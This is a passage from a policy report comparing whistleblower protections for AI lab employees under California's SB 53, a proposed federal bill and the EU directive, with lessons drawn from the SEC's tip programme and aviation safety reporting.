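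That worry is reasonable, but the final text keeps the subjective phrase and adds a threshold of 50 casualties, so the law is both vague and narrow. The letter also overstated existing protection when it said that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report substantial dangers to public health. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the act helps staff of listed companies if their disclosure involves fraud or a breach of financial regulations, so a safety warning alone would not be covered.

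Limiting who can receive a report seems a better way to protect companies than limiting what it can be about. A mistaken warning published in a newspaper could harm a lab far more than one sent in confidence to the Attorney General, which would take up some of the lab's time and perhaps lead to an awkward phone call.

### SB 53's first year

California hasn't published any figures on how staff have used the law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an anonymised yearly report on the employee disclosures it has reviewed, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for safety incidents. Employee reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't count them in the meantime. It wouldn't be surprising if courts had issued few rulings on the law after eleven months, since one Wells Fargo manager waited seven years for an order in his favour.

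Disputes like the dismissals at OpenAI can easily fall outside the law. Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissals to contact with outside safety organisations. Such organisations are not protected recipients, so SB 53 probably wouldn't have covered that contact even if OpenAI had dismissed the two men because of it. The executive OpenAI fired in January had raised child safety concerns, which would be unlikely to meet the law's catastrophic-risk threshold.

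SB 53 has nevertheless inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors at any company, whatever their job. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, with no minimum number of casualties. Permitted recipients would include regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with the power to act.

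An employee would complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a federal jury if the department hadn't decided it within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and damages. No contract could take these rights away or force the employee into private arbitration.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but want several changes. They object most to the words "appropriately respond", which no other federal whistleblower law uses. In our example, managers responded to the failed test by adding protections, though the researcher thinks anyone could bypass them. The lab could argue that its response was appropriate and the report therefore unprotected. Gitau and colleagues say the researcher would have to prove both the danger and the poor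 response. This seems a little pessimistic, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation. But courts would still need years of cases to settle what counts as an appropriate response.

The other large gap is equity. Suppose dismissal costs the researcher $200,000 in pay and $1 million in unvested equity, and reinstatement doesn't restore the equity. Double the lost pay would be $400,000, a third of the loss, if a court counts only salary, and $2.4 million if it also counts the equity. Gitau and colleagues find the case law unsettled and want the bill to mention equity explicitly. They also point out that many lab staff are on work visas and could have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, and that the bill doesn't address immigration status.

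They would add a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a disclosure was retaliation. California already applies this presumption to some whistleblower claims, but SB 53 does not contain it. The presumption would help a named reporter a great deal and an anonymous one much less, because the company could try to rebut it by showing that it did not know who made the report.

The bill has wide support among whistleblower groups but has moved slowly. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed protections that Sayidali and colleagues describe as nearly identical, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators could take it up later. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, recorded that on 23 July the Senate withdrew its motion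 to begin debating the defence bill. By mid-October, the House had passed its version but the Senate's had got only as far as a committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Negotiators often settle the final text in December, so it could still include the amendment.

The Great American AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026, according to ML Strategies. It has its own whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues rate below those in Grassley's bill. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the draft would also suspend state laws on AI model development, including California's, for three years. Laws of general application would stay in force, and these should include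 section 1102.5. Lab staff might therefore gain a federal right to report but lose SB 53's anonymous process, unless Congress wrote an exception for it.

None of these three proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### The European directive

EU Directive 2019/1937 sets minimum standards for whistleblower protection, which each member state writes into its own law. Since 2 August 2026, these protections have covered reports about breaches of the AI Act. They apply to employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, and to colleagues who help someone report.

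The directive handles anonymity better than the American laws do. It explicitly protects people who report anonymously and are later identified. Employees only have to show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The directive then presumes that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it had a proper reason. An employer can still argue that it didn't know who made the report, but the employee doesn't have to find evidence that it did.

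Staff may report to an authority without trying the company first. They can also report a breach that is very likely but hasn't happened yet, which would help a researcher who learns two weeks before a release that the lab plans to break the rules.

The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. The employee must normally have reported to an authority first and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can skip this step if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or that going to the authority would lead to retaliation or have little chance of success.

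The EU whistleblower directive covers reports of a danger only if the danger breaches the AI Act or another EU law in the directive's scope. It works through national employment law, so it can protect a researcher in Dublin or Paris but usually not one in San Francisco. A separate British law covers Google DeepMind's staff in London, and it protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety even if the danger breaks no law.

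### Trade secrets and security

Companies worry that whistleblower laws will expose valuable or dangerous information, and the worry is partly justified. A report about the failed test might explain how to get past the model's safeguards, and a criminal could use it. The three business groups in California also feared that hackers or foreign governments would steal the risk summaries that labs must send to the Office of Emergency Services.

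SB 53 addresses this by keeping employee reports out of public records and requiring officials to strongly consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before they pass a report to another agency. Like the federal bill, it doesn't protect disclosures to the public. A government office could still be breached, but the labs already share sensitive test results with outside evaluators, so they evidently accept some of this risk.

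A federal trade secrets law from 2016 also allows an employee to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The researcher could show the test log to a lawyer if they suspect that the lab broke SB 53. The exception gives the researcher less assurance when the danger doesn't involve a suspected violation of law, which is when they most need advice. The EU directive goes further and treats a qualifying report as a lawful disclosure of a trade secret.

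### The same concern sent four ways

Suppose the researcher is a covered employee in California and reasonably believes that leaving out the test result broke the lab's published safety framework. The table shows whether each law would protect the same report by each route. The last column assumes that the researcher works in the EU instead and believes that the lab breached the AI Act.

| Route | SB 53 | Federal bill, if enacted | EU directive |
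|---|---|---|---|
| Post on a verified forum | No | No | Only if it meets the conditions for going public |
| Internal channel | Yes, if the recipient has the right authority | Yes | Yes |
| State authority | Yes, for the Attorney General | Probably | Yes, for the national authority or the AI Office |
| Journalist | No | No | Only if it meets the conditions for going public |

On a forum such as Blind, the researcher would depend almost entirely on anonymity, though US labour law could protect part of the post. The National Labor Relations Act lets employees act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union, and this can include discussing them in public. A post asking colleagues to join a complaint about exit agreements, or about managers who threaten people for raising concerns, would probably be protected.

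A post about the test result probably wouldn't be protected. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the board that enforces the act ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because their call was about their patients' welfare and not their own working conditions. A model's safeguards are even less connected to a researcher's working conditions. The act also excludes supervisors, so a senior researcher who manages a team may have no protection. Even if a post is otherwise protected, an employer may be able to punish the employee for publishing confidential data in it.

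A researcher who reports a concern through the internal channel gets the monthly updates and the quarterly report to the directors, and the law forbids the lab from retaliating. If they report anonymously, they should keep proof that they made the report.

A report to the state Attorney General has the clearest protection under SB 53, and the lab doesn't find out about it straight away. But if the Attorney General requests the test log, the lab would suspect the four people who saw the result, as it would if the AI Office requested it. If the lab then punishes the researcher, its request to the security team for those four names would be good evidence that it was looking for the source.

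SB 53 and section 1102.5 don't protect a researcher who goes to the press, and the lab could both dismiss them and sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, but they acknowledge that this would be new in US law. In California, journalists can't be held in contempt of court for refusing to name a source, but the lab may still be able to identify the researcher from its own records.

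## What anonymous tips have achieved in finance

Most whistleblower laws help employees only after an employer has punished them. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, the SEC also pays people whose tips lead to large penalties for breaking securities law. They can withhold their names from the agency until it is ready to pay. The SEC has published figures on the programme for more than a decade, but no channel for AI staff has published any.

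### From a tip to an award

Suppose an accountant finds that managers at a listed company have recorded sales that never took place, and wants to tell the SEC without giving a name. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and the agency's rules describe roughly these steps:

1. The accountant hires a lawyer and signs the SEC's tip form under penalty of perjury. The lawyer checks the accountant's identity and keeps the signed form.
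2. The lawyer sends in the tip with the lawyer's own contact details. Staff in the SEC's Office of Market Intelligence, who include lawyers, accountants and market specialists, decide whether it deserves attention.
3. If it does, the SEC may open an investigation or inspect the company. Investigators can demand the sales records and put questions to the accountant through the lawyer.
4. If the case ends in penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website. The accountant then has 90 days to apply for an award.
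5. The staff who ran the case describe how much the tip helped. After several rounds of review, the SEC sets an award of between 10% and 30% of the money it has collected.
6. The accountant finally gives the SEC their name. The agency must verify it before paying, according to FindLaw's *Confidentiality of submissions*.

If the SEC collected $10 million, the accountant would receive between $1 million and $3 million, with the higher figure more likely. Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that people deserve the full 30% when that is $5 million or less, unless they took part in the misconduct, waited too long to report it or interfered with the company's own reporting system. In fiscal 2024, the SEC followed this presumption about 90% of the time.

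The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of what it collects, which can be much less than what a court orders. In one fiscal 2025 case, a whistleblower saved investigators a lot of time and qualified for an award, but received nothing because the SEC had collected nothing by then.

The public doesn't learn a whistleblower's name even after the SEC pays an award. In April 2026 the SEC awarded one person more than $50 million without naming the person or the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026).

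### A lawyer instead of an employment check

Anyone can send the SEC an anonymous tip without a lawyer, but they can't then receive an award, according to the SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip*. When the SEC (2010) proposed requiring a lawyer to verify each anonymous whistleblower's identity, it listed this among its measures to deter false tips. *Can I File an SEC TCR by Myself* says the lawyer must also agree to give the agency the whistleblower's signed form within seven days of a request. Someone who invents a story therefore risks prosecution for perjury, even though the SEC doesn't know who they are at first.

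The lawyer has to confirm who the person is, but not where they work. The SEC doesn't limit the programme to employees, and 38% of the people who received awards in fiscal 2024 were outsiders, such as investors or competitors. The SEC can accept tips from strangers because it can check the company's records.

For an insider, though, a careful lawyer's review works much like an employment check. The lawyer can look at the client's staff badge and contract, then ask how the client came to see the sales records. Many whistleblower lawyers also work for a share of the award, so they have a good financial reason to turn down weak cases.

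One person, the lawyer, still learns the accountant's name, just as a reviewer who checks badges for an open letter learns the signers' names. But the lawyer has a professional duty to keep the name secret and could lose their licence for revealing it.

Almost a quarter of SEC whistleblower award recipients had reported anonymously through a lawyer, according to the agency's 2016 annual report, which the National Law Review cites. The figure is old, but it shows that anonymous tips can succeed. Judging whether they succeed as often as signed tips would also require knowing what share of all tips were anonymous.

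### Tips, awards and money recovered

The number of tips has grown while the total value of awards has swung widely. The SEC's fiscal years end on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Tips without the two most prolific senders | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | About 11,000 | Nearly $600 million |
| 2024 | About 24,980 | About 11,000 | Over $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 15,000 | Over $60 million |

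Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips the SEC received in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The same two sent more than 14,000 in 2024. Excluding their tips, the number was flat between 2023 and 2024, so Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* suggested that the programme was levelling off. The number of tips from everyone else then rose by more than a third in 2025.

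Awards recovered somewhat in fiscal 2026, when the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in total (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). A few large cases dominate these totals. Partway through that year, three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded, while 14 others had each received less than $500,000 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size*).

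Fewer than 1% of tips to the SEC lead to an award, by any of three measures. The SEC made awards to 48 people in fiscal 2025, or about one for every 560 tips it received that year. Without the tips from the two prolific senders, the rate is about one in 310. But an award often comes years after the tip, so it may be fairer to compare the 65 awards of 2026 with the roughly 11,000 tips of 2023, which gives about one in 170.

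A tip can be useful without earning an award, for example if it leads to a penalty of $900,000. Of the 47 people who received awards in fiscal 2024, only 27 had prompted an investigation or inspection. The other 20 had contributed to one that was already open.

In fiscal 2026 the SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion and returned about $731 million to investors, according to the SEC (2026), but these totals include cases without tips. The amount collected in cases with tips can be roughly estimated from whistleblower awards, which have come to more than $2.4 billion since 2011. Since no award can exceed 30% of the money collected, the SEC and other agencies must have collected at least $8 billion in those cases. They would have collected some of it anyway, especially where an investigation was already under way.

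### Weak tips and slow payments

The SEC receives 27,000 whistleblower tips a year, more than 100 every working day. Sorting them takes time away from investigating the good ones, and the people who could use a sound tip may never read it. The SEC sometimes denies awards on the grounds that the information never reached its enforcement staff.

The SEC can ban people who make at least three frivolous claims, but only from seeking awards. It banned five people in fiscal 2025. A verified channel could block a repeat offender from the channel itself.

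Whistleblowers who apply to the SEC for an award can wait a long time. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received 396 applications and issued 163 final orders, though one order can settle several applications. It now rejects plainly unsuitable applications through a shorter procedure. In fiscal 2025 it turned down 275 people, and about 15% of those who got a final answer received an award.

The prospect of money alone can't do much to persuade someone to report. In the earlier example, an AI researcher who reported anonymously faced an expected loss of $75,000. An award of $500,000 would have to be at least 15% likely to make up for that. Beri and Baker found that money played some part in 27% of their 30 cases, though rewards were rarely available. At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral reasons. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to try to correct for people's tendency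 to give noble reasons for what they did.

### Research on the effects

Whistleblowers seem to help regulators win bigger cases. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde combined US government records of employees' allegations with data on enforcement actions over false financial reporting. Where a whistleblower was involved, companies and their staff paid larger penalties, guilty executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner. However, employees may be more willing to come forward about the worst frauds, which would bring harsh penalties even without a whistleblower.

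Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017) found that after employees made allegations, their companies became less likely to misreport their finances, and less aggressive in avoiding tax, than comparable companies. This matters more for safety than a larger fine does, because it suggests that a complaint can change a company's behaviour. But employees tend to complain when things are at their worst, so some of those companies would probably have improved anyway. Comparing them with similar companies reduces this problem but can't remove it.

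In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of what it recovers. When the financial incentives were greater, people filed more lawsuits. The government also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases, and a larger share ended in settlements. Critics of rewards worry that money attracts worthless claims, but if the extra lawsuits had been mostly worthless, those shares would probably have fallen.

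These studies support paying and protecting whistleblowers, but they provide only indirect evidence about anonymity because none of them separates anonymous reports from signed ones.

### Contracts that keep people from the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17 bans any action that impedes people from telling the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC brought a record 11 cases under the rule in fiscal 2024. In the largest, a JPMorgan company paid $18 million over settlements that allowed hundreds of clients to answer the SEC's questions but not to contact it first. Seven other companies together paid more than $3 million over contracts that, among other things, made employees give up their right to a whistleblower award.

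The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff waive whistleblower awards.

OpenAI was also a private company when insiders complained about its contracts in July 2024. In a letter to the SEC's chairman, they alleged that staff had to waive awards and needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the ban on criticising OpenAI made no exception for reports to the SEC. If the contracts had these terms, they closely resembled the ones that had led to fines elsewhere. The insiders wanted the SEC to inspect every such agreement, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make the company tell current and former staff about their rights.

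None of the 11 cases in fiscal 2024 involved OpenAI, but the year ended less than three months after the complaint became public. The SEC investigates in private, and many inquiries never lead to a public case. Orrick (2026) reports that the agency closed 1,095 matters without enforcement action in fiscal 2025. By March 2026, according to Debevoise, the SEC under the Trump administration was also putting less emphasis on cases under this rule.

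OpenAI's current policy addresses one of the main allegations by allowing staff to go to government bodies without telling the company. It is hard to know how much the complaint influenced this policy, since the press and a US senator were pressing OpenAI on the same point.

### People who report only to their employer

The SEC does much more to reward whistleblowers than to punish those who retaliate against them. By September 2024 it had given awards to 444 people but had brought only five cases over retaliation. Most whistleblowers who lose their jobs in retaliation therefore have to sue on their own.

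In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, even though Congress had also encouraged staff to report internally. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, had told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. The company dismissed him before he had reported anything to the SEC.

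Someone in Somers's position can still use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that led listed companies to set up hotlines. But they must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and they can't recover the double back pay that Dodd-Frank allows.

Under the ruling, an anonymous tip can help protect an employee who also reports internally. The Court noted that Dodd-Frank would protect someone who reported both to the SEC and internally, even if the employer retaliated over the internal report without knowing about the other one. The accountant could file an anonymous tip through a lawyer on Monday and complain to a manager by name on Tuesday. If the company dismissed the accountant for the complaint, it couldn't escape liability by proving it hadn't known about the tip. The lawyer's signed copy of the form would show that the accountant had filed the tip first.

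Companies would rather hear about problems before a regulator does, and the SEC tries to encourage internal reporting by giving larger awards to people who also report to their employer. One person received more than $37 million in fiscal 2024 after their persistent internal complaints led the company to investigate and report itself.

### Rewards for AI safety tips

Beri and Baker want governments to set up a similar office for AI. It would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform and pay tipsters 10 to 30% of any resulting penalties.

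The lawyer's role would be easy to copy. A lawyer could confirm that our researcher works at the lab, keep a signed account of the missing test result, and send an unsigned version to California's Attorney General or the European AI Office. Without an award to share, someone else would have to pay the lawyer, as Psst does.

A claim that a model's safeguards are inadequate is harder to check than a claim of fraud. Fraud has a legal definition, and an investigator can compare recorded sales with invoices and bank statements. No law defines how easy safeguards must be to bypass before they count as inadequate, and two competent researchers could disagree about the same test. A missing test result is a better subject for a tip, because whether the lab showed it to the people deciding on the release is a matter of fact.

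Fines against AI labs may also fail to provide a worthwhile reward. California's SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million, and the SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed that amount. Even a 30% share of $1 million would be $300,000, a quarter of the $1.2 million in pay and equity that our researcher could lose. European fines could be much larger. Under the AI Act, a company with worldwide turnover of $10 billion could owe $300 million, and a 10% share would be $30 million. However, the EU's whistleblower directive doesn't require governments to pay rewards.

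A share of the penalty is also a strange reward for preventing a disaster. If the researcher's warning persuades the lab to fix the model before release, there may be no penalty to share. Someone who waits until the model has caused $1 billion in damage could earn far more. The SEC has a mild version of this problem, since a longer fraud can bring a larger penalty. It cut eight awards in fiscal 2025 because people had waited too long to report. An AI office could avoid the problem by paying a fixed sum for any warning that leads to a retest or a delay, even if nobody broke the law.

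The SEC can already act on some AI safety concerns when a company has misled investors about them. Debevoise notes that the agency created a unit in 2025 to pursue fraud involving new technologies, including AI, but that by March 2026 it had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership. If our researcher's lab falsely told investors that the model had passed all its safety tests, the researcher could take the test log to a lawyer and file an anonymous tip. If the lab told investors nothing about its tests, the SEC would probably have no case, even if the model was dangerous.

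## What protected reporting has achieved in aviation

In American aviation, people report safety problems, including their own mistakes, and in return the regulator gives up some of its power to punish them. This is nearly the opposite of the SEC's approach, which is to pay people whose tips lead to penalties.

A crash led to the creation of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control on the way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots elsewhere, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Federal Aviation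 Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, asked NASA to build one, and ASRS opened in April 1976.

### From a named report to a public record

Suppose a pilot crosses a runway without permission because the painted markings were confusing. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe roughly these steps:

1. The pilot fills in a form, online or on paper. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details, and the rest describes what happened.
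2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. NASA's analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. If a controller has reported the same event, they combine the reports into one record.
3. An analyst may phone the pilot to clear up anything ambiguous.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and time and returns it to the pilot as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
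5. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the pilot or other people in the report.
6. The reports that analysts select for full analysis go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

If the markings could mislead the next crew, then before the last step NASA sends a de-identified alert to the airport or whoever else can fix them.

The report is therefore confidential when it arrives and anonymous afterwards. Analysts can question the pilot while they still know who it is, but a hacker or court that later obtained the records would find no name. (The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" similarly promised to delete anonymous signers' details after checking them.) The phone call is also a rough check on the source. The FAA lets anyone file a report without proving where they work, but a former airline captain would soon notice if the caller had never flown an airliner.

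After NASA returns the identification strip, analysts can't ask the pilot anything else, even if a similar report arrives a month later. Many reports also never reach the public database. InvestigateWest reported in an old article that NASA fully processed only about 20% of reports, with about ten part-time experts and a budget that hadn't grown since 1997. That share may have changed since.

### Why pilots use it

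The FAA didn't run ASRS itself because it recognised that its enforcement role would put people off reporting, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. NASA can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reports that might identify someone, and not to use ASRS reports in enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime.

In 2021, when NASA had received nearly 1.8 million reports, the FAA stated that nobody had ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA has an interest in saying so, but a pilot whom NASA had exposed would have had good reason to complain in public.

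Pilots also get something in return. The FAA may learn about the runway crossing from somebody else, such as the controller, and can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the competence to fly.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
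- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it. The stamped strip provides the proof.

The table applies these rules to a pilot with a clean record, assuming that the FAA finds out about the event from another source.

| What the pilot did | What NASA does with the name | Can the FAA penalise the pilot? |
|---|---|---|
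| Misread the markings and reported it after three days | Returns it | No, but it can record a violation |
| Misread the markings, knew at once, and reported it after three weeks | Returns it | Yes |
| Knowingly broke a rule and reported it the next day | Returns it | Yes, but not by using the report |
| Had an accident | Passes it to accident investigators and the FAA | Yes |
| Committed a crime | Passes it to the Justice Department and the FAA | Yes |

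Pilots have lost cases over these conditions. In a ruling published by Justia, an appeals court upheld the suspension of a pilot named Booher, whose violation was deliberate. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes another pilot who lost the waiver because the National Transportation Safety Board agreed that the conduct, although not deliberate, wasn't inadvertent either.

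### What the reports have changed

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, 69% of the 8,846 reports came from pilots and only 3% from mechanics.

NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It can't make anyone act on them, but some recipients do. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots wouldn't mistake the area for a taxiway. Another alert led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle near a navigation beacon.

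NASA also credits the system with contributing to much bigger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight, and crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and challenge one another's mistakes. These claims are harder to check than the one about the repainted "X", because accident investigations also supported these changes. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

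### Why the totals don't measure danger

A single report can show that a hazard exists, as a report from the United crew would have done in 1974, but other evidence is needed to show how often the hazard occurs. Reports to NASA fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the obvious explanation is that the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet.

Counting reports per flight wouldn't solve the problem, because the number also depends on who chooses to report. The waiver gives a pilot much more reason to file if a controller probably noticed the mistake than if nobody did. The public database is even more selective, because analysts choose what goes into it. Flight recorders are a better source for rates, because they log every early descent whether or not the crew reports it.

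### When the employer joins in

The ASRS waiver binds only the FAA, so an airline could still discipline the pilot. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) was designed to deal with this. Under an ASAP agreement, employees' reports go to a committee with one member each from the company, the union and the FAA, which tries to agree on what to do about them. If the committee accepts a report, usually neither the FAA nor the company punishes the employee, though crimes and deliberate disregard for safety don't qualify. The company can also send a copy of the report to NASA.

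An employee has to trust the company more under ASAP than under the ASRS, but the people who receive the report can fix the problem. The union's seat matters because a company representative alone might be tempted to treat an embarrassing report as misconduct.

Participation can be modest. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) recorded 1,072 reports from 292 member organisations in the first half of 2025, an average of fewer than four each. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that winter weather, better safety or lower participation might explain the fall.

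### Boeing's channels before 2024

Boeing has the same regulator, but reporting has worked much less well in its factories and engineering offices. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of safety management at the company. The experts read more than 4,000 pages of documents, used seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. They reported to the FAA in February 2024, a month after a panel called a door plug blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight.

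Boeing introduced an internal reporting channel called Speak Up in 2019. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, which contains the panel's findings, employees distrusted the channel's anonymity and didn't understand which of Boeing's several reporting systems to use. They preferred to raise concerns with their managers. That can be a healthy sign, but the panel couldn't confirm that Boeing tracked and resolved concerns raised this way. Boeing also didn't consistently tell people what had happened to their reports.

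Managers who set pay, promotions and discipline could also investigate safety reports, including reports from their own part of the company. This undermines even a channel that never records a name, because a manager who knows the team may guess who wrote the report.

More than 1,000 Boeing employees inspect aircraft, approve designs or do related work on the FAA's behalf. They are perhaps the closest match in aviation to a lab's safety team, because their job can require them to tell their employer that a product isn't ready. The panel found that a reorganisation had reduced the opportunities to retaliate against them, but some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and the order of furloughs. Some described changes to their assignments that they hadn't requested. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that some employees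 also told the panel they hadn't received an expected pay rise after raising safety concerns. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

The panel relied mainly on interviews and didn't estimate how many employees feared retaliation, so its findings show that the problem existed but not how common it was. The FAA has since found that a Boeing employee, trying to keep deliveries on schedule, pressured a co-worker who was acting for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX that the co-worker had judged non-compliant. Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine for this and other violations in January 2026, according to Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026).

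### Complaints under AIR21

The main legal protection for these employees is AIR21, a 2000 law that bars airlines and aircraft manufacturers from retaliating against staff who report safety concerns (Whistleblower Network News, *Report Details FAA's Overwhelmed System for Airline Safety Whistleblowers*). Congress later copied its burden-of-proof rules into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. OSHA handles retaliation complaints, while an FAA office investigates the safety concerns.

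From 2020 the FAA office received 728 complaints about aircraft safety and dismissed nearly four in ten before any fact-finding, according to a Seattle Times investigation carried by The Spokesman-Review. AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*, which summarises the same investigation, reports that more than 90% of complaints between 2020 and 2023 ended without the FAA finding a violation. The FAA disputed parts of the investigation and said it dismisses complaints for reasons such as missing information or repeated allegations.

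These figures aren't really comparable to the higher ones from company hotlines, where NAVEX found that investigators substantiated 69% of reports about product quality and safety. A hotline investigator checks whether a report is true, while the FAA office checks whether somebody broke a rule, and a true warning can describe a danger that doesn't involve a violation. People may also go to the FAA only after their company has rejected the complaint. Even so, an employee needs a very strong reason to risk a career on a complaint with less than a 10% chance of an official finding.

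Recent lawsuits suggest that retaliation is still a concern, although the allegations are unproven. Popa (2026), in *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit*, reports a claim that, to meet a deadline, Wisk Aero cut software testing that the FAA required, then fired the manager who reported it internally. Romero (2026), in *Boeing fires senior pilot weeks after he reports manager to HR*, reports a senior Boeing pilot's allegation that human resources forwarded his confidential complaint to the manager it was about, and that Boeing fired him within weeks.

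### What Boeing has changed

After the door plug came off, tips to the FAA about Boeing rose from 11 in all of 2023 to 126 between 5 January and the end of May 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). Boeing's factories probably didn't become more dangerous at the same rate. The FAA's head had asked Boeing that winter to share the agency's hotline details with all its employees, and he told reporters he would have been a little worried if reports hadn't increased, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

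Speak Up also received more reports. They rose 220% in 2024 and nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). Most of that growth therefore came in 2024, when the accident was in the news and the company was urging staff to speak up.

Boeing no longer assigns a report to the direct manager of the person who made it, and people can now follow their reports' progress on a private dashboard. Both changes address the panel's criticisms. The rule about managers may not go far enough, since the panel was concerned about the whole reporting chain, and a more senior manager can also affect someone's pay.

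The best evidence of improvement comes from surveys of Boeing employees who act for the FAA. An outside company conducted the surveys for Boeing under FAA oversight. The share who said they had experienced interference in the previous 12 months fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 8.9% in 2024. About two-thirds of the roughly 900 people surveyed in 2024 responded, so about 50 still reported interference. The surveys didn't cover ordinary factory workers, who also use Speak Up.

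The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and has been tracking Boeing's progress, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The transport department's inspector general is now examining how the FAA oversees Boeing and other manufacturers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

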